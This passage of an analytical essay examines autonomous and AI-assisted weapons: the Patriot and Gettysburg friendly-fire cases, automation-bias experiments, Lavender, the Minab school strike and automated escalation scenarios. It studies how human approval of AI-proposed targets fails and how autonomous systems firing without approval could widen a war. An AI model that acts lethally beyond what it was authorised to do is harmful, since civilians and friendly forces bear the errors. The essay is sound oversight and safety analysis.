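The sociologist Charles Perrow built a theory around failures of this last kind in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which argued that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. These systems have complex interactions, so a fault in one part can affect another that seems unrelated. They are also tightly coupled, meaning each step follows the last so quickly or rigidly that people have no time to work out what is wrong. Perrow thought the dangerous systems were those with both properties. A dam can fail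 quickly but is simple enough to understand, while mistakes at a university, which is complex, unfold slowly enough for someone to fix them.

His main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. In Scharre's retelling, a leaking seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, so no water got through, and a repair tag covered the light that would have shown the valve was closed. Pressure rose in the reactor and a relief valve opened to release it, but the valve stuck open and its indicator light failed. All of this took 13 seconds. The control room had some 2,000 alarms. The operators found the closed valve after eight minutes and the stuck one after two hours and twenty minutes. Nobody died, but the clean-up cost $1 billion.

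Autonomous weapons fit Perrow's description fairly well. Their software has to deal with weather, terrain, other units' signals and an enemy. Armies adopt them partly to reduce delay, but that delay also gives somebody time to notice a problem, which Perrow would call slack.

But an inevitable accident can still be rare. If a system fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it, the chance of at least one failure in *N* uses is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, which approaches certainty as *N* grows, for any *p* above zero. At one in a million, it reaches 63 per cent after a million uses. The same is true of human crews. Perrow's theory helps identify systems whose accidents will surprise their designers, but it gives no accident rate, so it can't establish that autonomous weapons fail more often than people do.

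### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

Patriot, the US Army's main air defence missile, shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. A battery's computers classify whatever its radar detects and display the results as icons. The battery also exchanges coded signals with friendly aircraft through a system called identification friend or foe (IFF), according to MIT Technology Review. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator approves. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator intervenes, which makes it an autonomous weapon under human supervision.

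John Hawley, a US Army psychologist, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he recalls that engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Little at that altitude can be confused with a missile, but Patriot had to work much lower, among friendly aircraft.

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait, according to the British accident summary quoted by The Register (2004). A Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and therefore as a threat to the battery. The identification friend or foe (IFF) system should have exposed the error but did not work. According to Scharre, the battery was in semi-automatic mode, and the operator accepted the classification and approved the shot. It killed both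 of the Tornado's crew.

Commanders then put the launchers on standby, so they could not fire until someone made them ready. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track of an incoming ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley believes the director only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so making a launcher ready was enough to fire it. The interceptor turned on its seeker as it neared the expected position, found no missile there, and locked on to an F/A-18 flown by Lieutenant Nathan White of the US Navy. White was killed instantly. Hawley doubts the crew knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft.

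A Patriot also mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which bombed the radar in response, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, still judged Patriot's missile defence a "substantial success". Crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas, and none did any damage. The board blamed the shoot-downs of friendly aircraft partly on IFF, which had already done badly in many exercises, and on poor communications that could leave a battery "very much alone". It also criticised a largely automatic way of operating, with operators trained to trust the software. That approach suited heavy missile attacks, but Patriot faced few missiles in Iraq in 2003, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, more than 4,000 for every missile it engaged.

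A weapon that rarely errs can still have a poor record if it has few enemy targets to engage. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights, or about one in 20,000. But it engaged only eleven targets in all, so friendly aircraft made up 18 per cent of them. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and Patriot had engaged them all, the same two errors would have been about 0.2 per cent of its engagements.

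The board acknowledged that it often lacked the data to determine exact causes. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, instead examined how the Army had come to rely on the system. Operational tests had already shown that the software could misclassify aircraft, but operators' training did not cover this. After the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot units had developed a culture of "trusting the system without question". According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had spent twelve years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of their aircraft-tracking skills had declined. The Army's own board of inquiry called Patriot "too lethal" for crews trained to "such a limited standard". Hawley had warned of much of this in an unpublished 1992 paper. He concluded that an automated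 weapon with a badly trained crew is, in practice, fully automated.

The Tornado shootdown suggests that a human in the loop is not sufficient, because a person approved that shot. White's death is closer to an accident of autonomy, since the director apparently did not mean to fire. Neither case shows the multiplication of accidents that Scharre fears. Each incident destroyed one aircraft, and commanders had ten days between them to change their procedures.

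Rules meant to prevent accidents can also weaken defences. After White's death, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley considers that this took Patriot out of the fight, because a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask. Luckily, there were no more missiles to intercept.

### USS Vincennes and USS Gettysburg

People make similar mistakes when they choose every target themselves. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes, while fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. Crew members had told the captain that the airliner was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. Navy investigators later found that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded the plane climbing.

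*Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) counts the Vincennes and Patriot shoot-downs as evidence that flaws in how the military buys and develops software contribute to accidents. The Vincennes shoot-down is usually blamed on a frightened crew using working equipment, but the design of the ship's displays gives the paper's claim some support. The large displays did not show altitude, so sailors had to read it from a small screen and work out for themselves whether the aircraft was climbing.

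The equipment on USS Gettysburg was plainly faulty. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser was defending an aircraft carrier in the Red Sea against missiles and drones from the Houthis, a Yemeni armed group, when it fired two missiles at American F/A-18s returning to the carrier. The two people in the first jet ejected before the missile hit. The other missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the second jet. The cruiser's crew had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) and The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* give detailed accounts of the Navy's investigation, which came out a year later.

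The Gettysburg's IFF was not working properly, and the sailors on watch did not know. Link 16, the network ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. People on the ship believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Even so, the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement.

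The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the carrier's group. In a summary quoted by Janes, the Navy blamed a lack of joint training and of "forceful backup", which seems to mean that nobody challenged the decision firmly enough. Investigators still held the commanding officer responsible. They called the decision to fire "neither responsible nor prudent" and thought people at several levels could have prevented it.

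In those five minutes, a launcher firing every 10 seconds could have fired 30 shots. The Gettysburg fired two, presumably because people had to decide on each shot.

The case also weakens Scharre's point about human variety. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF software problem was "not just a cruiser issue" but existed "across the board". Crews on different ships were therefore relying on the same flawed information, a common-mode fault that occurred even with humans in the loop. Yet more than 30 American warships took part in these operations, and the Gettysburg is the only one publicly known to have shot down an American jet. Other crews may have distrusted their screens, or never faced the same combination of problems.

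Separate sources can be wrong in the same way even when they don't share a machine. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes a firefight in Afghanistan in 2009 in which radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm where the enemy was. Ramos authorised his Rangers to fire, and they hit the wrong location and wounded two of their own side. He thinks autonomous weapons may work on the open ocean or at high altitude, but not in close combat among civilians. His story is good evidence that well-trained people with plenty of information still make mistakes. It doesn't show whether software would have done better, though Ramos suspects that an AI system flagging contradictions might have helped.

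### Submarines and airliners

Some organisations have run dangerous, tightly coupled systems for decades with few serious accidents. Hawley, drawing on the organisational researchers Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, gives air traffic control, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier flight decks as examples. People in these "high-reliability organisations" stay wary when all seems well and try to catch small errors before they grow. If these organisations are the right model, safety depends more on the organisation than on the technology, and a careful military could use autonomous weapons with few accidents.

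Hawley would like armies to work this way but doubts that they will. Fourteen years after the shoot-downs, he judged that Patriot units still did not qualify. Training was not much longer, soldiers changed jobs before they were proficient, and tests still produced incidents like those of 2003. Air defence crews also get less useful practice than flight-deck crews, who constantly launch and land aircraft. One general described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Ding credits the political scientist Scott Sagan with first applying the rival theories to nuclear command. Sagan expected the high-reliability view to hold up better there, but the near misses he found gave more support to Perrow.

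Civil aviation supports the case for automation. Airliners spend most of each flight on autopilot, and flying became much safer as automation spread, though better engines, training and air traffic control also helped. But airlines have advantages that armies lack. They make tens of millions of flights a year in fairly similar conditions, which reveals rare faults. Investigators publish what they find, regulators can ground a whole fleet, and nobody is trying to trick the autopilot.

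Automated aircraft still have accidents. In June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft was still flying normally, but the pilots misunderstood what it was doing and stalled it, and all 228 people on board died. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after software that relied on a single faulty sensor repeatedly pushed their noses down. Every aircraft of that type had the same design, but regulators grounded the fleet only after the second crash, more than four months after the first. If a fleet of autonomous weapons shared a fault, battle conditions might trigger it in many of them on the same day.

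### Why no sound accident rate exists

A fair comparison would count wrong attacks per opportunity for autonomous and human-controlled weapons in similar conditions. Nobody has such figures, and it isn't clear what counts as an opportunity. Patriot's two shoot-downs were 18 per cent of its engagements, or one for every 20,000 coalition flights. The Defense Science Board noted that 60 Patriot units could have made millions of observations of friendly aircraft, which would put the rate at around one in a million. There is no equivalent figure for human crews because nobody records each time they observe a friendly aircraft and correctly hold fire.

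Investigators must also establish what went wrong, which has been difficult in 2026. On 2 March, during the war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15Es, whose six crew members all survived. CENTCOM's first statement, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses". New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* favoured the theory that a Kuwaiti Patriot was responsible. Sources quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter, and so a human pilot. The losses could therefore be classed as a failure of automation or as human error, depending on which account is correct.

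Then on 4 December an American F-16 pilot ejected over the Strait of Hormuz. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) reports the military's preliminary assessment that the cause was "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". The full investigation has only begun. Neither case is known to involve a fully autonomous weapon, and such weapons are still too rare to have much of an accident record.

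Tests could in principle measure how often a weapon attacks wrongly. To be 95 per cent confident that it does so in fewer than one in 20,000 encounters, a tester would need about 60,000 encounters without an error. Simulations can supply that many, but they cover only situations that somebody thought to simulate. A significant software update may make the old results unreliable, and a real enemy will try things that the testers did not. In *Remarks by Paul Scharre to the United Nations Group of Governmental Experts*, Scharre (2017) told diplomats that constant change in the technology, which has since become faster, made it hard to say whether autonomous weapons would bring more precision or more accidents.

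How much more reliable an autonomous weapon must be than a human crew depends on how much worse its failures are. If a crew's mistake leads to two wrong shots, as on the Gettysburg, and a fault in an autonomous launcher leads to twelve, the launcher would have to fail less than one-sixth as often to do less harm on average. Software might well achieve this over an empty sea. But even if each launcher rarely fails, a hundred could still fail together, and the harm would depend on how much ammunition they carry, how quickly someone can stop them, and how many share the same software.

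## Does a human who approves each strike catch the machine's mistakes?

Comparisons between autonomous and human-controlled weapons usually assume that a person who must approve each attack will stop some of the wrong ones. How much this helps depends on the share of wrong targets the reviewer rejects, *c*, and the share of right targets the reviewer rejects, *a*. If software proposes *N* targets and a share *e* of them are wrong, the force makes *N* × *e* × (1 − *c*) wrong attacks and gives up *N* × (1 − *e*) × *a* right ones. The table assumes 1,000 proposals, 100 of them wrong.

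| Reviewer | Wrong targets rejected (*c*) | Right targets rejected (*a*) | Wrong attacks | Good targets lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 100 | 0 |
| Rejects a fifth at random | 20% | 20% | 80 | 180 |
| Looks carefully | 80% | 10% | 20 | 90 |

Random rejection prevents 20 wrong attacks, but nobody would call it judgement. A human reviewer is useful only if *c* is well above *a*.

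Three problems can push *c* towards zero. The reviewer may have automation bias, a tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt, as Patriot crews did in 2003. The reviewer may also have too little time to look at each target, or have no information that the software lacks. The opposite error, rejecting correct output, raises *a*. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion, and the Vincennes crew's mistake about the airliner was an example.

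### Experiments with civilians, cadets and soldiers

In the largest experiment on this subject, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked about 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, each person had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds an adviser then gave an opinion, and the participant could switch answers. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether they described it as thoroughly tested or still in testing, and whether its advice was right.

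Participants switched in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. After adjusting for other factors, Horowitz and Kahn estimated that the chance of switching on an AI's advice was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 per cent for those with the most. They see this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners know just enough to be overconfident. People who had identified every practice aircraft correctly switched on AI advice about 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who had got them all wrong.

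But switching can correct a mistake as well as introduce one. The average participant got only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, hardly better than guessing, so many had good reason to take advice.

Future officers accepted the AI's wrong advice less often. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test in May 2025 to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the comparison group in 9.0 per cent. Those trials include many in which the AI was right. For trials with wrong advice alone, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for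 the comparison group, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials, and the public in 45.1 per cent. These figures probably overstate distrust of the AI. The paper describes these as trials in which the AI contradicted the participant. But the 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, about 44 per cent of them with AI advice, which makes some 519 trials. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include nearly every easier round with AI advice, even those in which the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right and had no reason to switch. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

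The test was also easier than approving strikes in that participants committed to an answer before they heard the advice, whereas an officer reviewing a list of proposed targets sees the software's conclusion first. The test could not measure errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the software did not flag it.

People defer more to a machine when the evidence is less clear. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues ran two simulations in which participants had to tell enemy fighters from civilians under uncertainty. A robot adviser contradicted them at random, and they reversed their decision in most of those cases.

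*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, reports two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a close replica of a real targeting system. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from software, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The researchers found no sign of automation bias. The difference between human and software sources disappeared when participants received more detailed information, according to Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*.

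This is the most relevant group that anyone has tested, and the result seriously challenges the assumption that people rubber-stamp strikes. But the main finding is about how willing people were to approve strikes, not whether they could tell wrong targets from right ones. A general distrust of software would raise *c* and *a* together. A commenter on Bruce Schneier's blog post about the study, *AI for Military Support* (2026), also wondered whether people behave differently when they know researchers are watching. Shereshevsky calls the study "a single study with clear limitations".

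Better software may make reviewers less alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. If software is wrong about one target in 1,000, an officer who reviews 50 a day will meet an error about once in three weeks, and may well have stopped checking by then. More accurate software can still reduce the number of wrong attacks, even if reviewers become less alert. In the table, the careful reviewer lets through 20 wrong attacks. If the software made a tenth as many errors, there would be 10 wrong attacks even if the reviewer caught none of the errors.

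### Lavender and the twenty-second check

Even a sceptical officer needs time to check each target. If software proposes 30 targets an hour and the officer spends three minutes on each, the backlog grows by ten an hour. Hill and Gerras (2026), who teach at the US Army War College, expect officers in this position to improvise, perhaps by approving targets in batches, accepting recommendations without checking them, or changing the software's settings so that fewer decisions reach them.

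The best-known example is Lavender, an Israeli system that picked out suspected militants in Gaza after the Hamas attack of October 2023. In April 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine published accounts from anonymous intelligence officers who had used it. One, quoted by Hill and Gerras, said "I would invest 20 seconds for each target" and described having "zero added value as a human". According to +972, officers used those seconds mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The magazine also reported errors in as many as 10 per cent of cases (Keating, 2026, *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*).

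*Black Box Warfare* says Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the war. At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve them all in about 206 hours. If a tenth were errors, about 3,700 people were wrongly listed. Checking that a target was male would have caught only the women and girls among them.

Much of this is disputed. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post investigation, think the early reports that decisions took seconds were "likely incorrect". They think the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. Nobody outside the military has seen records of how long approvals took, so the twenty-second figure comes from what a few officers told journalists.

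The two versions would call for different remedies. Training might help if individual officers trusted Lavender too much. But if commanders had decided that a 10 per cent error rate was acceptable and told officers to approve strikes on that basis, training would have changed little, because officers who did so were following the rules.

### The school in Minab

An officer who approves each strike will catch few of the software's mistakes without a separate source of information. Suppose the software picks the wrong building for one in 100 targets. An officer with their own up-to-date sources might miss one in ten of those errors, which would leave one wrong strike per 1,000 targets. But if the officer looks at the same old file as the software, they may miss nearly all of the errors, and the rate stays close to one in 100.

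Something like this may have happened on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, when two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. More than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised by Erfan (2026) in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. The US military had listed the site as part of a base. Satellite images showed that walls and a separate entrance had since been added, and public sources mentioned the school. But reviewers who had only the old information "would have had little reason to doubt" the target, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

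Several accounts of what went wrong have appeared since. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that the cause was probably ordinary human error and unlikely to be new technology. In July, three sources told CNN that officials had ignored, for "expediency", repeated warnings from the Pentagon's own targeting platform that the intelligence was old and needed checking, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times report of faulty databases and an overlooked note identifying the site as a school.

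In September, officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that the causes included outdated imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported that month in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led US forces in the region, believes that a human made the final decision, but he was not involved in it.

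The Pentagon could settle some of this by publishing its findings, but it had not done so by late November. Lawmakers say Central Command, which ran the campaign, has had a first version of the report since April, according to a CNN story carried by KEYT.

Palantir's denial is compatible with most of these accounts. Software that ranks the sites in a database can work as designed and still recommend a school if the database lists it as a barracks. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, quotes former officials who say that the systems largely did what their makers programmed them to do and that the people using them may have been unable to keep up.

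What the reviewers knew matters more for judging human approval. If they had only the old file, another hour with it would not have helped. If CNN's sources are right, the software's warning was correct and people overrode it to save time, which is nearly the opposite of automation bias. If staffing cuts left nobody to compare new images with old ones, the reliance on AI resulted from a budget decision made long before anyone approved the strike. These explanations could all be partly true, and in each of them human approval failed to prevent the mistake.

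### The Chinese ship

In another case from the same war, someone did catch the mistake. CNN reported on 18 September 2026 that US forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring because of an incorrect intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN relied on four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

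*False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), published in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, is the fullest summary. According to this account, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a chatbot to combine public information with secret signals intelligence about the ship's cargo, then used AI to write a report on the result, which circulated within the military. Aircraft were in the air and personnel were preparing to board when a closer review found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. One source said the incident "almost started a war", which is an opinion about what China would have done.

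Keating calls this a textbook case of automation bias. That may be right, but nobody has reported how the analyst checked the chatbot's answer or exactly how the reviewers found the error. Several people did act on the report before anyone looked closely at its evidence. A finished report doesn't show how its author reached the conclusion. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford, told Keating that bad analysts have always failed to pass on their uncertainty, but that AI makes it easier to feel confident while knowing less about where the data came from.

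The review worked partly because there was time for it. Boarding a ship takes hours of preparation, and a commander can call it off until the boarding party arrives. A missile strike based on the same report would have left much less opportunity to reconsider.

### Is approval already a formality?

Some people conclude from cases like these that human approval is a formality, and that removing it would add little risk. Hill and Gerras come close to this view, arguing that in high-intensity war, insisting on human decisions will at best "maintain an illusion of human control", while the delays make the whole force less effective.

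Human approval probably adds little where the enemy sets the pace, as when an officer has nine seconds to assess an incoming missile. But in Gaza and Iran the attackers largely set the pace themselves, and many of their targets were buildings, like the school in Minab, which could not move while analysts checked them. If comparing recent satellite images with old ones took half an hour per target, checking all 1,000 of the first day's targets would have taken 500 hours, or about 63 eight-hour shifts. Planners had picked many of those targets before the war, so analysts could have done much of the work in advance.

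The experiments also give some evidence that reviewers can help. Cadets mostly resisted wrong advice when they could see the evidence, and the Israeli participants were, if anything, too suspicious of the machine. Even a reviewer who spends only 20 seconds on each target limits the pace to 180 targets an hour, and can stop approving strikes after the first reported mistake.

Token approval can do harm, however, because planners who count it as a safeguard may accept less accurate software or older data than they would for a weapon that chose its own targets. This is a good reason to distrust official assurances that a human is in the loop, but it doesn't justify removing the human.

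The alternative is to make approval work, which requires giving the approver enough time, separate information and real power to say no. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, propose that the Pentagon name one accountable person for each engagement that involves AI-generated targets, require careful review of each target at every stage, and keep logs that investigators can read. This would clarify who was responsible, but it would not update an old file that the named officer relied on. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, suggest that commanders ask where a system's data came from and how often it is updated. Someone who had asked this about Minab and insisted on an answer might have prevented the strike.

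Reviewers also need to see what the software left out. An essay in War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes two problems. In automation bias, a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the software recommends. In the other, the software has removed the alternatives before the commander looks, and scepticism about the remaining options will not bring them back. The essay mostly blames institutions, because doctrine and promotion criteria determine whether officers treat judgement as a duty or as an obstacle. An officer who must explain every refusal but no approvals will learn to approve. Refusing a plainly unlawful order raises further questions about the chain of command, but most wrong targets look lawful to the person approving them.

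Even if reviewers judged every target correctly, they would not limit how many targets a force attacks, because they consider each case on its own merits and not the total. Shereshevsky compares a hypothetical human process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year with an AI system that finds 50 in a day, or about 18,000 in a year. Armies used to leave many lawful targets alone because they lacked the capacity to find or attack them.

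### Training and interfaces that have helped

People recommend specific remedies more confidently than the evidence supports. West Point cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as comparable civilians, and the difference remained after adjustment for their practice scores and knowledge of AI. Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain it, but they did not assign anyone to training at random. Cadets may differ from other students in ways that a survey doesn't measure, and the civilians took the test three years earlier, before most people had used a chatbot.

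The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested, which was a sensible response to that information. The description made almost no difference to the civilians. This suggests that telling trained users how well a system has performed can change how much they rely on it, which helps only if the description is accurate. In the experiment, the description was no guide to whether the advice was right, because the researchers had decided that at random.

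In *Black Box Warfare*, showing participants the data behind a recommendation made them treat the machine more like a human analyst. This is an improvement if the machine is good, but would make things worse if the explanation were persuasive and the target wrong. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that the most effective designs make users engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Explanations that were simplistic or hard to follow could increase misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI. Officers could record their own judgement before they see the software's, as participants did in the aircraft experiments. This would be inexpensive, but nobody has tested whether it works in a real targeting cell.

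After Minab, US Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, and Palantir changed Maven so that it re-examines the underlying intelligence before recommending a target. Some targeting experts also want automatic comparisons with public services such as Google Maps to flag anomalies for a person to review. These comparisons could help more than another person's approval because a public map is a separate source, whereas software that rereads the same database would add much less.

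Nobody has published figures on whether these changes have reduced errors. The military could find out fairly easily by planting known errors among the proposed targets in an exercise, much as airport security services insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them. Counting how many wrong targets and how many right ones officers reject would give *c* and *a* directly, both for officers with twenty seconds and for those with ten minutes.

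## Could automated forces start or widen a war that nobody chose?

Automated forces could start a battle that nobody ordered. It would usually become a war only if leaders decided to escalate, but they would have to decide quickly, with poor information, after some of their own people had died.

Suppose two rival states, A and B, have sent armed drone boats into a disputed strait during a crisis. Each government lets its boats fire in self-defense without human approval, because a boat may be sunk before approval arrives. One of A's boats swerves to avoid a fishing net. B's software classifies the turn as the start of an attack, and the nearest B boat fires. A's software detects the launch and fires back. Other B boats receive the data over their network and join in, and a missile hits a crewed patrol ship. Minutes later, both governments learn that sailors have died, and each has records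 showing that the other side attacked first.

Only the first shot in this sequence was a mistake, and each later shot correctly followed rules people had written for responding to events that had really happened. More accurate software would make the first error less likely, but it would not stop the exchange once it had started.

Whether the exchange dies out depends on *R*, the average number of further shots each shot provokes. If *R* is below 1, a single mistaken shot leads to an average total of 1/(1 − *R*) shots, which is two when *R* is 0.5 and ten when it is 0.9. If *R* is above 1, the exchange will tend to grow until somebody stops it or the weapons run out. With an *R* of 1.5 and two seconds to detect and answer each launch, two forces with 200 missiles between them would fire them all in about 22 seconds. Software allowed only to shoot down incoming missiles should keep *R* low,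 but allowing it to attack the launcher as well could push *R* above 1.

In the story, both governments must have given that permission before any war began. Horowitz points out that leaders generally want to avoid limiting their own choices about escalation. They can also decline to retaliate afterwards. After the Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, Iran did not widen the war, and within three weeks it accepted a ceasefire with Iraq. But Iran was exhausted after eight years of fighting and much weaker than the United States, so a stronger state might have responded differently.

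An automated battle could also be hard to end. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, warned that if combat became too fast for people to control, they might fail to contain escalation and find it harder to end the war. For instance, a drone with no radio link cannot receive news of a ceasefire.

### The stock market crash of 6 May 2010

Something like this has already happened in finance. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed within minutes. At its lowest point the Dow Jones index was down about 9 per cent on the day, but it regained most of the loss before the market closed.

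American regulators traced the crash largely to one automated sale of futures, contracts whose value follows the stock market. The selling program set its pace by trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders' programs bought the contracts and resold them to one another within seconds, which raised the volume and made the selling program sell faster. Prices kept falling until the futures exchange's software halted trading for five seconds, after which buyers returned. Prosecutors later also blamed a trader in London who had placed fake orders, and people still dispute how much each cause contributed.

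Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, use the crash as evidence that algorithms can trigger each other in ways their owners did not intend. They also cite a harmless case from 2011, when two booksellers' pricing programs pushed an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million on Amazon. One program set its price just below the rival's and the other about 27 per cent above, so each round of updates raised both prices.

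Financial markets differ from war in several ways, and some of the differences make war look worse. The futures exchange could halt trading for everyone, and regulators had authority over all the traders. Altmann and Sauer acknowledge that no such authority exists between states. Exchanges also cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices, but nobody can undo the sinking of a ship. Small market crashes happen often, so regulators can learn from them, whereas rival armies will not test their software against each other.

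Other differences make war look safer than automated trading. Weapons have to travel to their targets, and they run out. Governments can keep their forces apart, or require human approval until fighting starts, while trading programs deal with one another all day. The crash shows that programs can follow their instructions and together produce a result nobody wanted, but it can't be used to estimate how often armed forces would do the same.

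### Altmann and Sauer on strategic stability

Strategic stability means that rivals feel no pressure to strike first, even in a crisis. The physicist Altmann and the political scientist Sauer argue that autonomous weapons would undermine it in two ways.

In an arms race, each state fears that a rival will gain an advantage by removing its human operators, so each has a reason to remove its own first. Altmann and Sauer quote Robert Work, then the Pentagon's second-ranking official, who said in 2016 that the United States would not let machines decide to kill but might have to reconsider if a competitor did.

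Drone swarms could also make a crisis less stable. If two swarms were close together, their software might have a fraction of a second to react to signs of attack, and it could mistake sun glint for a rocket flame. Leaders might also attack deliberately. Swarms would be cheap, hard to defend against, and risk few of the attacker's own people, so leaders would have a strong incentive to strike first.

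The incentive to strike first depends on how much each weapon can destroy. If a single-use drone destroys one enemy drone four times in five, a state that launches 100 of them destroys about 80 and loses more drones than the enemy does. But if the enemy keeps twenty drones in each container, a few well-aimed drones could destroy a hundred. Missiles that carried several warheads created a similar problem in the Cold War, because one warhead could destroy a missile carrying many. Altmann and Sauer cite these missiles as a classic source of instability.

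They also worry that drones could attack the antennas and sensors on which nuclear forces depend. Burgess Laird gives an example in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020). In a future Baltic war, NATO uses drone swarms to attack air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory on the Baltic, to help drive out an invasion force. Russia's nuclear forces rely on some of the same networks, so Moscow could mistake the attack for the start of an attempt to disarm it. Laird adds that if one side slowed its attacks to signal restraint, software written to exploit every opening might attack harder.

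Operation Spiderweb was a partial test of the nuclear argument. Ukrainian drones damaged nuclear-capable Russian bombers, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. However, people chose the targets, and Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had no reason to fear that a nuclear strike would follow. A similar raid by the United States would be a much harder test.

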